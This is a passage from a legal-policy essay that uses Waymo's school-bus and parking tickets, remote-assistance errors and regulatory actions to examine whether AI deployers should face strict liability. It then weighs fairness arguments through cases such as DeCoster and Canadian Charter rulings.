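Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has received thousands of tickets since 2024, so its record is probably the best evidence so far of how a large AI deployer responds to penalties that apply regardless of fault. Most of the tickets were for parking. The most serious came from the school district in Austin, Texas, which ticketed Waymo because its cars kept driving past school buses that had stopped for children.

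### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off, the bus moves or its driver waves them on. Cameras on Austin's school buses photograph vehicles that break this rule. The resulting tickets are issued under a city ordinance, not the state's laws for driverless vehicles. According to the school district, Austin ISD, the vehicle's owner commits a civil offense and owes $300. An unpaid fine cannot lead to an arrest warrant, and the violation does not go on the owner's driving record.

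The city council passed the ordinance in 2016, according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. Waymo did not carry passengers in Austin until years later, but the ordinance suits a robotaxi fleet unchanged because it fines the owner. It comes close to strict liability with a civil penalty. Waymo could have objected, as it could to a Texas police citation, that the traffic rule binds an "operator" and the company is not one. It paid its tickets, so no hearing officer had to decide that question.

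Waymo later explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Nobody at Waymo chose this behavior, which came from combining two features that each made sense alone.

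The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo traced 12 tickets to the fault, the first from September 25. By then a video from Atlanta had shown a driverless Waymo steering around the front of a school bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of the video (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while studying a rise in such events, and the company corrected it in all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

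On November 20 the district's lawyer wrote that Waymo's cars had committed five more violations since the company's November 5 letter about the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. The Texas Tribune notes that Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, so the city could not order a pause either.

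Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on December 5 while again declining to suspend service near schools. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but did not change how they drove, because all of them already had the November update. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed.

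The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. By early March it had issued 25 tickets, and Waymo had paid each one on time, Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune. He took the payments as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing, though they may show only that someone at Waymo was processing the tickets. Another Waymo car passed a bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

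In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus tickets since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer vacation, when far fewer school buses run.

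### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had a human cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, gives a preliminary account of the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. After three cars drove past the bus, the Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars when a situation is unclear: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms, the folding stop signs on the side of the bus, were still out. The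 car behind the Waymo did the same, and there was no crash.

The software had done better than both the human drivers around it and the person advising it. It is hard to call this a purely autonomous violation, since the car had stopped and went on only after a human gave it a wrong answer. But Texas law would presumably still treat the driving system as the operator, because the standard definition of remote assistance, which NTSB quotes, covers only information or advice.

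A court that required fault could at least consider whether a person was at fault here. The agent probably made an honest mistake, which would rule out any offense that requires intent, but may have been careless in answering. If the agent was a Waymo employee, as The Texas Tribune describes these workers, ordinary vicarious liability could make Waymo liable for that carelessness without any legal theory about software.

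The agent's mistake was not the only factor. Waymo decided when its cars request help, what the agents can see, and whether one person's "No" is enough to send a car past a bus. Dividing the blame takes time, and the safety board had not finished doing so when it published its account in March. The ordinance doesn't require it, because the owner owes $300 whether the mistake was in the code, the design of the question, or the agent's answer.

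The incident also shows that human approval can fail, as it might with the bakery's logins. The safety board has described only one such case in detail, so it is unclear how often this happens at Waymo.

### Parking tickets in San Francisco and Austin

Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* reports, using data from San Francisco's transportation agency, that Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in the city in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* puts the fines for those 8,309 tickets at $957,008. In 2024, the company received 589 tickets and owed $65,065 for them.

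The growth looks smaller relative to the size of the fleet. Waymo had about 300 cars in the city in 2024, according to heise online's *Waymo*, and Electrek reports more than 1,200 across the whole Bay Area in mid-2026.

| | Tickets | Cars | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco, 2024** | 589 | About 300 | About 2 |
| **San Francisco, January 1 to July 19, 2026** | 4,131 | Over 1,200 in the Bay Area | About 6 |
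| **Austin, from 2024 to July 2026** | At least 83 | About 200 | Under 1 |

Waymo's fleet grew about fourfold while its yearly rate of tickets grew almost thirteenfold, so tickets per car seem to have roughly tripled. This estimate is crude, because some of the 1,200 cars work outside San Francisco, which would make the true increase larger, and Waymo may have reached 300 cars only late in 2024, which would make it smaller. Each car may also have made more trips, and tickets per trip would better measure how well the cars park. The figures therefore do not show that Waymo's parking got worse, but they give no sign that the fines made it much better.

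Three locations account for about 15% of the tickets. The city issued 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street. A company with hundreds of tickets from one address almost certainly knows about the problem, and it could tell its cars to stop somewhere else. There may be no legal space within a reasonable walk, or Waymo may have decided that a convenient stop is worth an average fine of $115, which is the "license fee" complaint from *Dotterweich*. The fines come to about $2 per car per day at the 2026 rate, and Electrek quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman as saying that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo".

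Sources conflict on how many parking tickets Waymo received in Austin. Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* cites city figures showing 20 from November 2024 to the end of May 2026. Dnistran's *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* summarizes city records that *The Wall Street Journal* obtained, which show $9,325 in fines. Waymo had paid $7,433 of that on 83 tickets.

The lower count cannot be complete, because 20 tickets would have to average $466 each to reach $9,325, and the largest single fine, for parking in a space reserved for disabled people, was $519. The *Journal*'s total is better, and the two extra months it covers are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even 83 may be too low. The violations Dnistran lists by type add up to a few more, which suggests that 83 covers only the tickets Waymo had paid.

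On either count, a Waymo car gets far fewer parking tickets in Austin than in San Francisco. Waymo presumably uses much the same software in both cities, so the difference probably comes from how much legal curb space each city has and how many officers patrol it.

### Why police wrote so few tickets for moving violations

An officer can give a robotaxi a parking ticket because the fine applies to the vehicle. Moving violations are harder to ticket. When a robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno in September 2025, the police had no driver to cite.

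Texas police can cite someone for a robotaxi's violation, but doing so takes much more work than stopping a human driver. Axios reports that officers in Austin must describe the violation in a sworn affidavit and submit it to the municipal court. The court must then determine which company representative to summon, and it has few ways to make a corporation obey its orders. Austin police had issued only six of these citations to autonomous vehicles by the time of the report. The school district, which relies mostly on cameras, needed about seven months to issue 25 tickets for a single type of violation. A legislature that makes companies strictly liable for their vehicles' driving may therefore achieve little unless it also makes the tickets easy to issue.

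California's notices of noncompliance were meant to solve this problem, but there seems to be no news coverage from July through November 2026 of how many were issued or what the state's DMV did about them.

The DMV has meanwhile used a stronger power by barring Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and a Waymo on Highway 280 had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. It is unclear whether any police notices contributed to the decision.

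Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere in the United States. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's regulator has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Waymo committed about half a percent of Austin's school bus violations during the seven months in which it received 25 tickets. The district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000, according to School Transportation News. The total for all drivers over those seven months would have been roughly 5,000. The same cameras recorded all drivers, which makes this comparison fairer than most.

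Whether half a percent is a lot depends on how much of Austin's driving Waymo does. Its 200 cars would be half a percent of the traffic if the city had 40,000 cars, and it has many more than that. But robotaxis drive all day, and if each one drives as far as ten ordinary cars, Waymo would be doing no worse than average in a city with 400,000 cars. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* is that Waymo's record on this rule was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. It was probably worse, but working out by how much would require mileage figures for the hours when buses run.

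Pickford told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Koopman puts the repeat rate for ticketed drivers at only 2%. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. If 7,000 violations a year were spread evenly over 500,000 drivers, about 1.4% of drivers would get a ticket in any year, whether or not they had been ticketed before, and 2% is not far above that. The comparison also counts Waymo's whole fleet as one driver, so every ticket after the first is a repeat. This is partly fair, since one software correction can reach every car, but a person who drove as much as 200 robotaxis would also get more than one ticket.

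Koopman also suggests a points system for autonomous vehicles and argues that a human driver who broke the school bus rule dozens of times would probably have lost their license. That is true of tickets that go on a driver's record, but Austin's camera tickets don't, so a human owner could get 25 of them without losing their license.

Crash statistics are much more favorable to Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. After the researchers removed duplicate reports and bumps too minor for a person to report to the police, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injuries. In Austin, they had 4% more crashes, but the sample was small.

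The study ends before the August 2025 release, so it doesn't cover the software in the cars that passed the school buses. Crash figures also wouldn't reveal such a fault until a car hit someone. Still, the figures complicate the district's demand for a pause. During a pause, some of Waymo's passengers would have traveled with human drivers, who crash more often on average, and it is uncertain whether the gain in children's safety would have outweighed that risk. The Austin sample is too small to help much in deciding.

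### Whether the tickets changed Waymo's behavior

The timing is consistent with deterrence, but also with other explanations. On October 30, Waymo decided to correct the software, five weeks after the first ticket it traced to the fault. In the meantime, a federal investigation had opened, and the Atlanta video was public. Waymo's own monitoring had also detected a violation on September 22, before that first ticket. Any of these could have prompted the correction, and Waymo might have made it without outside pressure.

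Comparing places with and without a penalty, as the research on traffic cameras does, would not separate these causes. Waymo sent the same update to all the affected cars, so if Austin's tickets improved the software, cars in cities that issued no tickets got the improvement too, and the comparison would show no effect.

The fines were also very small. Twenty-five tickets at $300 come to $7,500. The pause the district wanted would have idled about 200 cars for roughly eight hours every school day. If each car earned $10 an hour, a made-up and probably low figure, one day's pause would have cost about $16,000, more than twice the total fines. Koopman mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to avoid them, and as far as he knows Waymo did neither. So the company could have done more while its engineers worked on the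 software, but the fines gave it almost no financial reason to. By that school year the district had cameras on essentially all its buses, so low detection doesn't explain the weak incentive. The episode is therefore a poor test of strict liability with fines large enough to matter.

Waymo refused a request to pause in Austin from a school district that could only fine it, but it left freeways across the country after one regulator restricted its permit to ban freeway driving. The two cases differ in other ways, including the danger of freeway driving and the amount of publicity, so they are only weak evidence that companies respond more to the possible loss of a permit than to fines.

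The tickets may have mattered more as evidence than as a penalty. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a violation. The district's dated list of violations gave its lawyer grounds to dispute Waymo's claim that the problem was fixed, and the district's reports led to the safety board's investigation.

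San Francisco could run a better test of whether the fines themselves change Waymo's behavior. Waymo could change where its cars pick people up at one address without changing it at others. If the city raised the fine at 85 North Point Street, and tickets fell there but not at similar addresses, that would be good evidence that the company responds to the size of the fine.

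## Whether it is fair to punish a deployer who took every care

A fine can make companies more careful and still be unfair to the company that pays it. Under the rule in *Storkwain*, a court would convict the pharmacy chain, which had tested its AI agent for months, as readily as a rival that had tested nothing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Strict Liability*, legal commentators have almost unanimously criticized courts for holding that statutes that do not mention a guilty mind do not require one.

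Their main objection has four steps:

1. Punishment condemns someone as a wrongdoer, as well as taking their money or liberty.
2. People deserve condemnation only for something that was their fault.
3. Strict liability convicts without proof of fault, so it will convict some people who were not at fault.
4. It therefore condemns some people who do not deserve it.

Someone who defends strict liability can deny one of the first two steps, argue that the people it convicts are at fault after all, or admit the injustice and accept it for the sake of enforcement. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a philosophy paper, describes the last defense and notes that many readers will think it gives up justice too easily. This defense is a version of Baron Parke's argument about the difficulty of proving knowledge, and people who make it usually add that the penalties must be light. It is weaker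 for AI than for drugs or food, because a deployer's records often show whether it was careless.

### Condemnation and fair warning

The same paper mentions an English offense of being found drunk on a highway. A man was convicted of it even though he was on the highway only because police officers had carried him there. His conviction seems unfair because he could not have avoided it, at least once he was drunk, and because he was blamed for something the police did.

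The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed the first of these complaints. According to Nayfeld's *Criminal Responsibility*, Hart held that the state may punish only people who broke the law, had certain basic capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey. He based this rule on liberty and justice rather than usefulness. If the state punishes only those who could have obeyed, people can avoid punishment by obeying, and can plan their lives accordingly. According to *Philosophy 34*, teaching notes from Pomona College, Hart thought Jeremy Bentham had failed to explain excuses by their good effects, since punishing innocent people can also have good effects.

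The complaint that strict liability unfairly punishes careful deployers is weaker for a large deployer, which can budget for its fines, than for a six-person bakery, which cannot plan around a rare fine.

The second complaint concerns blame and applies to businesses of any size. A. P. Simester, a theorist of criminal law, argues that strict liability does the most wrong in offenses that carry a stigma, because the conviction labels as a criminal someone who is not one. The label is mild for a pharmacy convicted of selling medicine on an invalid prescription, but severe for a retailer convicted of discrimination because of its hiring tool. People who read about the retailer's conviction cannot tell whether it was careful, because the offense has the same name either way.

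### Wootton and the purpose of a trial

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist who sat as a magistrate for decades, rejected the idea that criminal courts should condemn people. In lectures published in 1963, she argued that the courts' job is to prevent harmful acts and that they are bad at measuring wickedness. A law against selling medicine without a genuine prescription exists to stop such sales, and an accidental sale puts the same drugs in the wrong hands as a deliberate one. Wootton would have made strict liability the normal rule for every crime. A trial would establish what had happened, and the court would consider the offender's state of mind only afterward, to help choose the measure most likely to prevent another offense.

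Wootton's approach suits software rather well. After an agent has accepted a forged prescription, it is most useful to learn how to keep it from accepting another. This does not necessarily justify a fine. If the vendor has already fixed the problem, a court following her approach might do nothing. If there is no fix, the court might order the pharmacy chain to have a pharmacist confirm every sale of strong painkillers. The orders that British ministers will be able to give robotaxi companies are closer to her idea than a fixed penalty is.

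Hart objected that under her scheme any accident, even an obvious one, could bring the state into a person's life. This is a serious objection to applying the scheme to ordinary people, but much less serious for a pharmacy chain, which inspectors can already visit whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Wootton's argument also has a practical problem. A judge may regard a conviction as a neutral finding that a sale took place, but customers and journalists will not. As long as they treat convicted companies as wrongdoers, the first step of the objection is true, whatever the courts intend. A legislature that agrees with Wootton would do better to use civil penalties or corrective orders, which involve no conviction.

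### Whether deploying a fallible system is a fault

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom suggested in 1960 that a person convicted under strict liability may have been at fault before the events the court examines. He may not have been careless on the day of the violation, but he chose to enter a business in which he knew violations could happen. In a related argument about a law that protects migratory birds, Robbins (2012) says that people who operate oil rigs, or do anything else they should expect the law to regulate, should meet a higher standard than everyone else.

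Choosing to enter a business gives a company fair warning, which partly answers Hart, but it does not show that the company deserves blame. It is not wrong to open a pharmacy, even knowing that somebody will eventually present a very good forged prescription.

Simons (1997), in *When is Strict Criminal Liability Just*, gives the example of a legislature that responds to a series of forest fires by proposing five years in prison for anyone who causes one. Law professors object that this would punish people who were not at fault, so the legislature rewrites the offense as *knowingly* carrying a match in or near a forest, with the same sentence if the match causes a fire. The new offense has a mental element, but Simons argues that it is still strict liability in substance, because carrying a match is not bad enough to deserve such a punishment. An offense of "knowingly deploying an AI agent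 that fills a forged prescription" would have the same defect, because the chain's knowledge that it deployed the agent is no reason to blame it.

Wasserstrom's reply works only if the decision to deploy the agent was wrong. Suppose 1,000 forged prescriptions reach the chain each year, and the chain knows that its pharmacists would accept 50 of them and the agent would accept 10. If it is a fault to use the agent knowing that it will make 10 unlawful sales, it is a worse fault to use pharmacists knowing that they will make 50, so the chain is at fault unless it closes.

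However, a lower error rate does not prove that the chain is blameless. The agent's ten mistakes may include a crude forgery that any pharmacist would have noticed. A forger who finds a way to fool the agent can also use it at every branch in one afternoon, whereas he would have to fool hundreds of pharmacists one by one. A chain that learns of such a weakness and does nothing about it is at fault, even if its total is still below 50.

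The chain could also have used the agent and its pharmacists together. If a pharmacist checked every sale of strong painkillers and caught half of the forgeries the agent missed, five unlawful sales would remain. To decide whether the chain should have paid for that check, a court would have to compare its cost with the harm it prevents, which is how courts decide negligence. If the chain loses on that ground, the penalty is fair, but it is for carelessness, which a court can punish without strict liability.

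In other cases, the decision to deploy is itself wrong. Simons thinks it can be fair to hold someone who is already doing wrong responsible for more of the consequences. His main example is a robber who causes a death, although he doubts that this can justify punishing the robber as severely as a deliberate murderer. By the same reasoning, a company that runs robotaxis in Texas without the required authorization has little reason to complain if it must also pay for running a red light, even if careful testing would not have prevented the violation.

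### When a violation is good evidence of carelessness

The legal scholar Mark Kelman defends strict liability by comparing it with rules that most people accept. Simons illustrates the argument with a state that requires liquor stores to see two forms of identification from every customer. An owner who asks for a single photo card instead may have good reasons to think her method is better, and may even be right, but she is still guilty. Such a rule is clearer than an instruction to "take reasonable care", but it leads to the conviction of a few careful people. Kelman argues that strict liability has the same benefit and the same drawback.

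Simons agrees only in part. He thinks a clear rule is a fair substitute for a negligence standard if nearly everyone who breaks it has been careless, but he points out that nobody would accept a flat ban on causing death as a simpler version of homicide law.

A traffic violation is good evidence that a human driver was careless, since someone who runs a red light has usually not been paying attention. It is much weaker evidence that a company operating a fleet was careless. Suppose a careful driver runs one red light in ten years. A robotaxi that drives just as well but covers ten times the distance will run one a year, and a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis will run 1,000 a year. Even several hundred violations may therefore show only that the company has a large fleet.

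Accepting a forged prescription is weak evidence of carelessness even for a human pharmacist, because forgeries are meant to deceive people who are paying attention. If the law required pharmacies to telephone the doctor before releasing strong painkillers, failing to call would be much stronger evidence of carelessness, because a pharmacy chain would know exactly what to do and could program its AI agent to do it every time.

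### Whether the company that profits should pay

A company that saves money by using AI should perhaps also bear the cost of the AI's mistakes. Abbas argues in *Corporations Choose Differently* that businesses often seek out risky or innovative activities to raise their profits, knowing that precautions cannot make those activities safe enough. He rejects the idea that taking precautions amounts to choosing not to harm anyone. He thinks a business must compensate the people it harms even if it was not negligent.

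This is a good argument for compensation. If a robotaxi breaks a pedestrian's leg, either the pedestrian or the company has to bear the loss, and only the company was making money from the trip. But paying for an injury is different from deserving blame for it. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* discusses two imaginary people, Fate and Fortune, who are equally careless. Fate's carelessness hurts somebody and leaves him with a ruinous debt, while Fortune's hurts nobody and costs him nothing. How much someone owes a victim can therefore depend on luck, though on most views blame should not.

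The profit argument supports only a small penalty for the unopened box of painkillers. Nobody needs compensation, and the chain made a few dollars at most from the sale. The state could fairly take that money, but it would need another reason to fine the chain thousands of dollars or convict it.

### Companies and the people who pay their fines

The objection is weaker when the defendant is a company. A company cannot go to prison, and it has no private life for an unexpected punishment to disrupt. Hart was concerned with the freedom of individuals, which a fine on a large company barely affects.

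The complaint about undeserved blame is harder to dismiss. Abbott and Sarch point out that companies can face criminal charges when their defective procedures cause serious harm, particularly when the harm is hard to trace to any one person's wrongdoing. If a company can deserve condemnation for its procedures, then a company with good procedures can be condemned undeservedly, as the careful chain is.

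Real people also end up paying. If the chain has 100 million shares, a $20,000 fine costs its owners a fiftieth of a cent per share, which is too little to cause hardship, and they have also gained from whatever the agent saves. Larger fines might lead to higher prices or fewer jobs, but so might a rent increase, which nobody regards as punishing the staff. Unlike a rent increase, however, a conviction can affect employees' reputations. A pharmacist who leaves the chain after its widely reported drug conviction may have to explain to her next employer that she had nothing to do with it.

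A large fine on the bakery comes out of its owner's income, and customers will treat the bakery's conviction as the owner's. So it matters much less that the defendant is a company when the company is small. Small companies are also the least able to prevent an AI system's violations.

### Prison for two egg executives

The stakes are higher when prosecutors charge individual managers. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld prison sentences for two executives who did not know their company was shipping contaminated eggs.

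Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010, an estimated 56,000 Americans got salmonella poisoning from contaminated eggs in an outbreak that officials traced to the company. One child spent eight days in intensive care, and the antibiotics that saved him damaged his teeth so badly that dentists had to cap them in steel. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court had applied to the supermarket president in *Park*. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

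The DeCosters had not been careful. Some tests of the Iowa hens and barns had found salmonella since 2006, and positive results became more frequent, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, but the courts found that they did not fully apply the same methods in Iowa. Federal inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed an inspector to release eggs he had held back for poor quality, and the trial judge found that the DeCosters knew about the bribery.

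The DeCosters argued that it was unconstitutional to imprison them for something they had not personally done. Judge Murphy, who wrote the main opinion, answered that the law was punishing them for their own failure to prevent the violation, and that they had been negligent. She considered their three-month sentences relatively short. She thought the convictions did not gravely damage their reputations, because they were for misdemeanors rather than felonies. Her view of the harm to their reputations is hard to believe, because their company had made tens of thousands of people ill.

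Judge Gruender agreed with the result only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He read *Park* as requiring negligence before a court may convict an officer for a subordinate's violation. One of the other two judges dissented, so there was no majority without him. The decision therefore gives little support for imprisoning an officer who took reasonable care.

But Gruender also wrote that a court may imprison someone for a strict liability offense that rests on the person's *own* conduct. If a court regards the pharmacy's AI agent as something like a subordinate, the manager who installed it is guilty only if she was negligent. If the court regards it as a tool, the unlawful sale might count as the manager's own act, and Gruender's reasoning would not protect her.

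Judge Beam, dissenting, thought the sentences violated the Constitution because the DeCosters had no guilty mind. The government had conceded that it knew of no one at Quality Egg who had been aware of the contamination. A rule requiring the company to test its eggs took effect only on July 9, 2010, so Beam thought the charges really concerned a few weeks that summer. Large egg farms find it very hard to avoid salmonella, and the company had voluntarily recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once it learned of the problem. He added that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison.

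Beam's legal argument is more persuasive than his description of the facts. He was right that the best-known precedents involved only fines or probation, but he called the DeCosters' conduct almost wholly blameless despite four years of warnings. FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?* reports that he did not dispute his colleagues' view that purely vicarious liability could not justify prison. Murphy's opinion is less definite, since she distinguished the earlier cases that had reached that conclusion without saying whether they were right.

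If a manager at the pharmacy chain reads in every weekly report that the agent is accepting prescriptions from a clinic that closed last year, and does nothing, she resembles the DeCosters. A short prison sentence would not be unfair merely because she didn't know about a particular sale. But if another manager tested the agent, read the reports and found nothing wrong, imprisoning her would be unjust, even if it made other managers more careful. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth has argued that, as a safeguard, strict liability should be removed from every offense that carries a prison sentence.

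### Canada's rule against prison without fault

Canada has made a similar safeguard part of its constitution. British Columbia had made it an offense to drive while suspended or banned, even if the driver did not know about the suspension. The minimum penalty was a prison sentence, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Section 94 BC Vehicle Act Reference*. The province asked the courts whether the law was compatible with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which had come into force in 1982.

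In *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a law breaches section 7 of the Charter if it combines imprisonment with absolute liability, under which people can be punished even if they took every care. Section 7 allows the state to take away a person's liberty only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". The court said that administrative convenience could justify such a law only in exceptional conditions, such as a war, a natural disaster or an epidemic, though Justice Wilson thought that nothing could justify it.

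The court refused to hold that absolute liability is unconstitutional on its own. In *R. v. Pontes (P.)*, it later upheld absolute liability for the same British Columbia offense because the driver no longer risked prison.

The American court in *DeCoster* treated the length of the sentence as important and found three months short enough. In Canada, even one day in prison would be too much for an offense of absolute liability. The Canadian rule is easier to apply and protects careful managers better. It would not necessarily have kept the DeCosters out of prison, since a legislature may still authorize prison terms for negligence.

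The rule reflects Hart's concern for liberty more than the objection about blame. A Canadian court can still convict someone who did nothing wrong, as long as the penalty is only a fine. Companies get even less protection. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 7*, an official guide to the Charter, explains that corporations have no rights of their own under that section. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Charter's ban on cruel and unusual punishment does not protect them either, according to Bennett Jones' *Corporations are not Entitled to the Constitutional Right Against Cruel and Unusual*. The law firm adds that a fine must still be proportionate to the seriousness of the offense and the offender's degree of responsibility.

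The principle that punishment should be proportionate to responsibility conflicts with deterrence, which requires a fine well above the harm when the authorities miss most violations. A deployer that took every care has very little responsibility for the violation, so a proportionate fine would be small. A judge cannot satisfy both aims, and the more careful the deployer was, the larger the gap between the two fines.

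Canadian companies can already face some penalties even if they took every care. A judgment of Canada's Federal Court describes a law on environmental penalties that does not allow a due diligence defense. BGIS received penalties over halocarbons, a family of refrigerant chemicals, from the cooling systems of two buildings it managed. It argued that the nature of the equipment and the limits of the technology made compliance impossible. A deployer whose AI system will always make a few mistakes could make a similar argument.

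### What victims and human workers could complain about

Letting careful deployers off can also be unfair. Suppose a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus as a child is about to cross the road. If the child is not hurt, the family cannot claim damages, and under a fault-based law, a careful company owes no penalty either. The child's parents may reasonably feel that nobody has taken the violation seriously.

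*Legal and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. If you knock over someone's vase, the owner will expect an explanation, even if a running child pushed you into it. Whether you deserve blame depends on your answer. The robotaxi company likewise owes the parent an explanation, and she should not have to prove carelessness before the company has to give one. But if the explanation is good, her complaint does not justify a conviction.

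Human workers have a stronger complaint than deployers, because the law sometimes punishes them for the same violations even when they are not at fault. Simons describes *State v. Miller*, in which a Minnesota driver spilled hot coffee on himself, hit the accelerator and went over the speed limit. The court did not think he had been negligent in bringing the coffee into the car, but it upheld his speeding conviction. If a robotaxi company could avoid a speeding fine by proving it had been careful, it would have a defense that Miller did not, even though it has far more opportunity to prevent speeding than he did.

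Equal treatment does not necessarily require strict liability for everyone, since a legislature could also give Miller a defense. But it should have a good reason before giving that defense only to businesses that replace their drivers. Deployers should not be treated more harshly than people either. A person who enters a computer system by mistake usually commits no crime, so it would be unequal to convict a careful company of hacking because its agent entered one.

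The Minnesota court also mentioned a driver who ran a red light because his brakes failed without warning. It accepted that he should not be guilty, since the failure was beyond his control. Simons finds the distinction obscure, because extraordinary care would have prevented either violation. One driver could have checked his brakes every morning, and the other could have avoided drinking coffee in the car.

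When a robotaxi's software sees a red light and misjudges it, the mistake seems more like a driver's error than a brake failure, because the software is doing what the driver used to do. The comparison to brakes, which a robotaxi company would prefer, seems right for a camera that suddenly stops working. If every software mistake counted as a mechanical failure, a driverless car could never commit a traffic violation, while human drivers would still be punished for theirs.

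If the law penalizes only carelessness that someone can prove, it may also often penalize the employee nearest the machine and miss the company that put them there. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. The same could happen to the remote assistant who gave the Waymo in Austin a wrong answer, since that mistake is easier to prove than a flaw in how Waymo designed the question. Making the company pay regardless of fault removes one reason to look for a worker to blame, though a prosecutor could still charge the worker.

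## Strict liability with a due diligence defense

A due diligence defense would resolve the careful deployer's complaint. Under this middle rule, the state still has to prove only the violation, but the company is not liable if it proves that it took all reasonable care. Canada has used the rule for most regulatory offenses since 1978, and Britain has a version for companies whose staff commit fraud. Darryl Slabe wants to adapt the British version to AI.

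### A landfill beside a creek

In 1970, the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired Cherokee Disposal to get rid of its garbage. Cherokee covered the springs that fed a nearby creek and piled garbage on top of them, until the mound came within twenty feet of the water. The garbage polluted the creek, and a court convicted Cherokee. The authorities also charged the city with discharging the waste, or causing or permitting its discharge. The maximum fine for a first conviction was $5,000.

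Before *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) reached the Supreme Court of Canada, four lower courts had reached four different results: an acquittal, a conviction, a quashed conviction and an order for a new trial. They disagreed partly because they thought they had to either require a guilty mind or allow no defense at all. Justice Dickson of the Supreme Court rejected both options.

Dickson thought it was virtually impossible to prove wrongful intention in most regulatory cases. But he found no evidence that absolute liability makes people more careful, and he asked what else a company would do if it were already taking every reasonable precaution. Economists would answer that it might do less of the activity or pay for research. Dickson was also not persuaded that courts are too busy to consider fault. He reasoned that judges already hear evidence of care when they decide the sentence,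 so they could hear it before the verdict instead.

He put the burden of proof on the accused because it is usually the only one who knows what it did to prevent the violation, especially if it is a large and complex corporation. The court then divided offenses into three classes:

1. **Mens rea offenses.** The prosecution must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. A regulatory offense belongs here only if the statute uses a word such as "knowingly" or "wilfully".
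2. **Strict liability offenses, in the Canadian sense.** The prosecution must prove the forbidden act beyond a reasonable doubt. The accused escapes by proving, on the balance of probabilities (that is, as more likely than not), that it took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. Public welfare offenses normally belong here.
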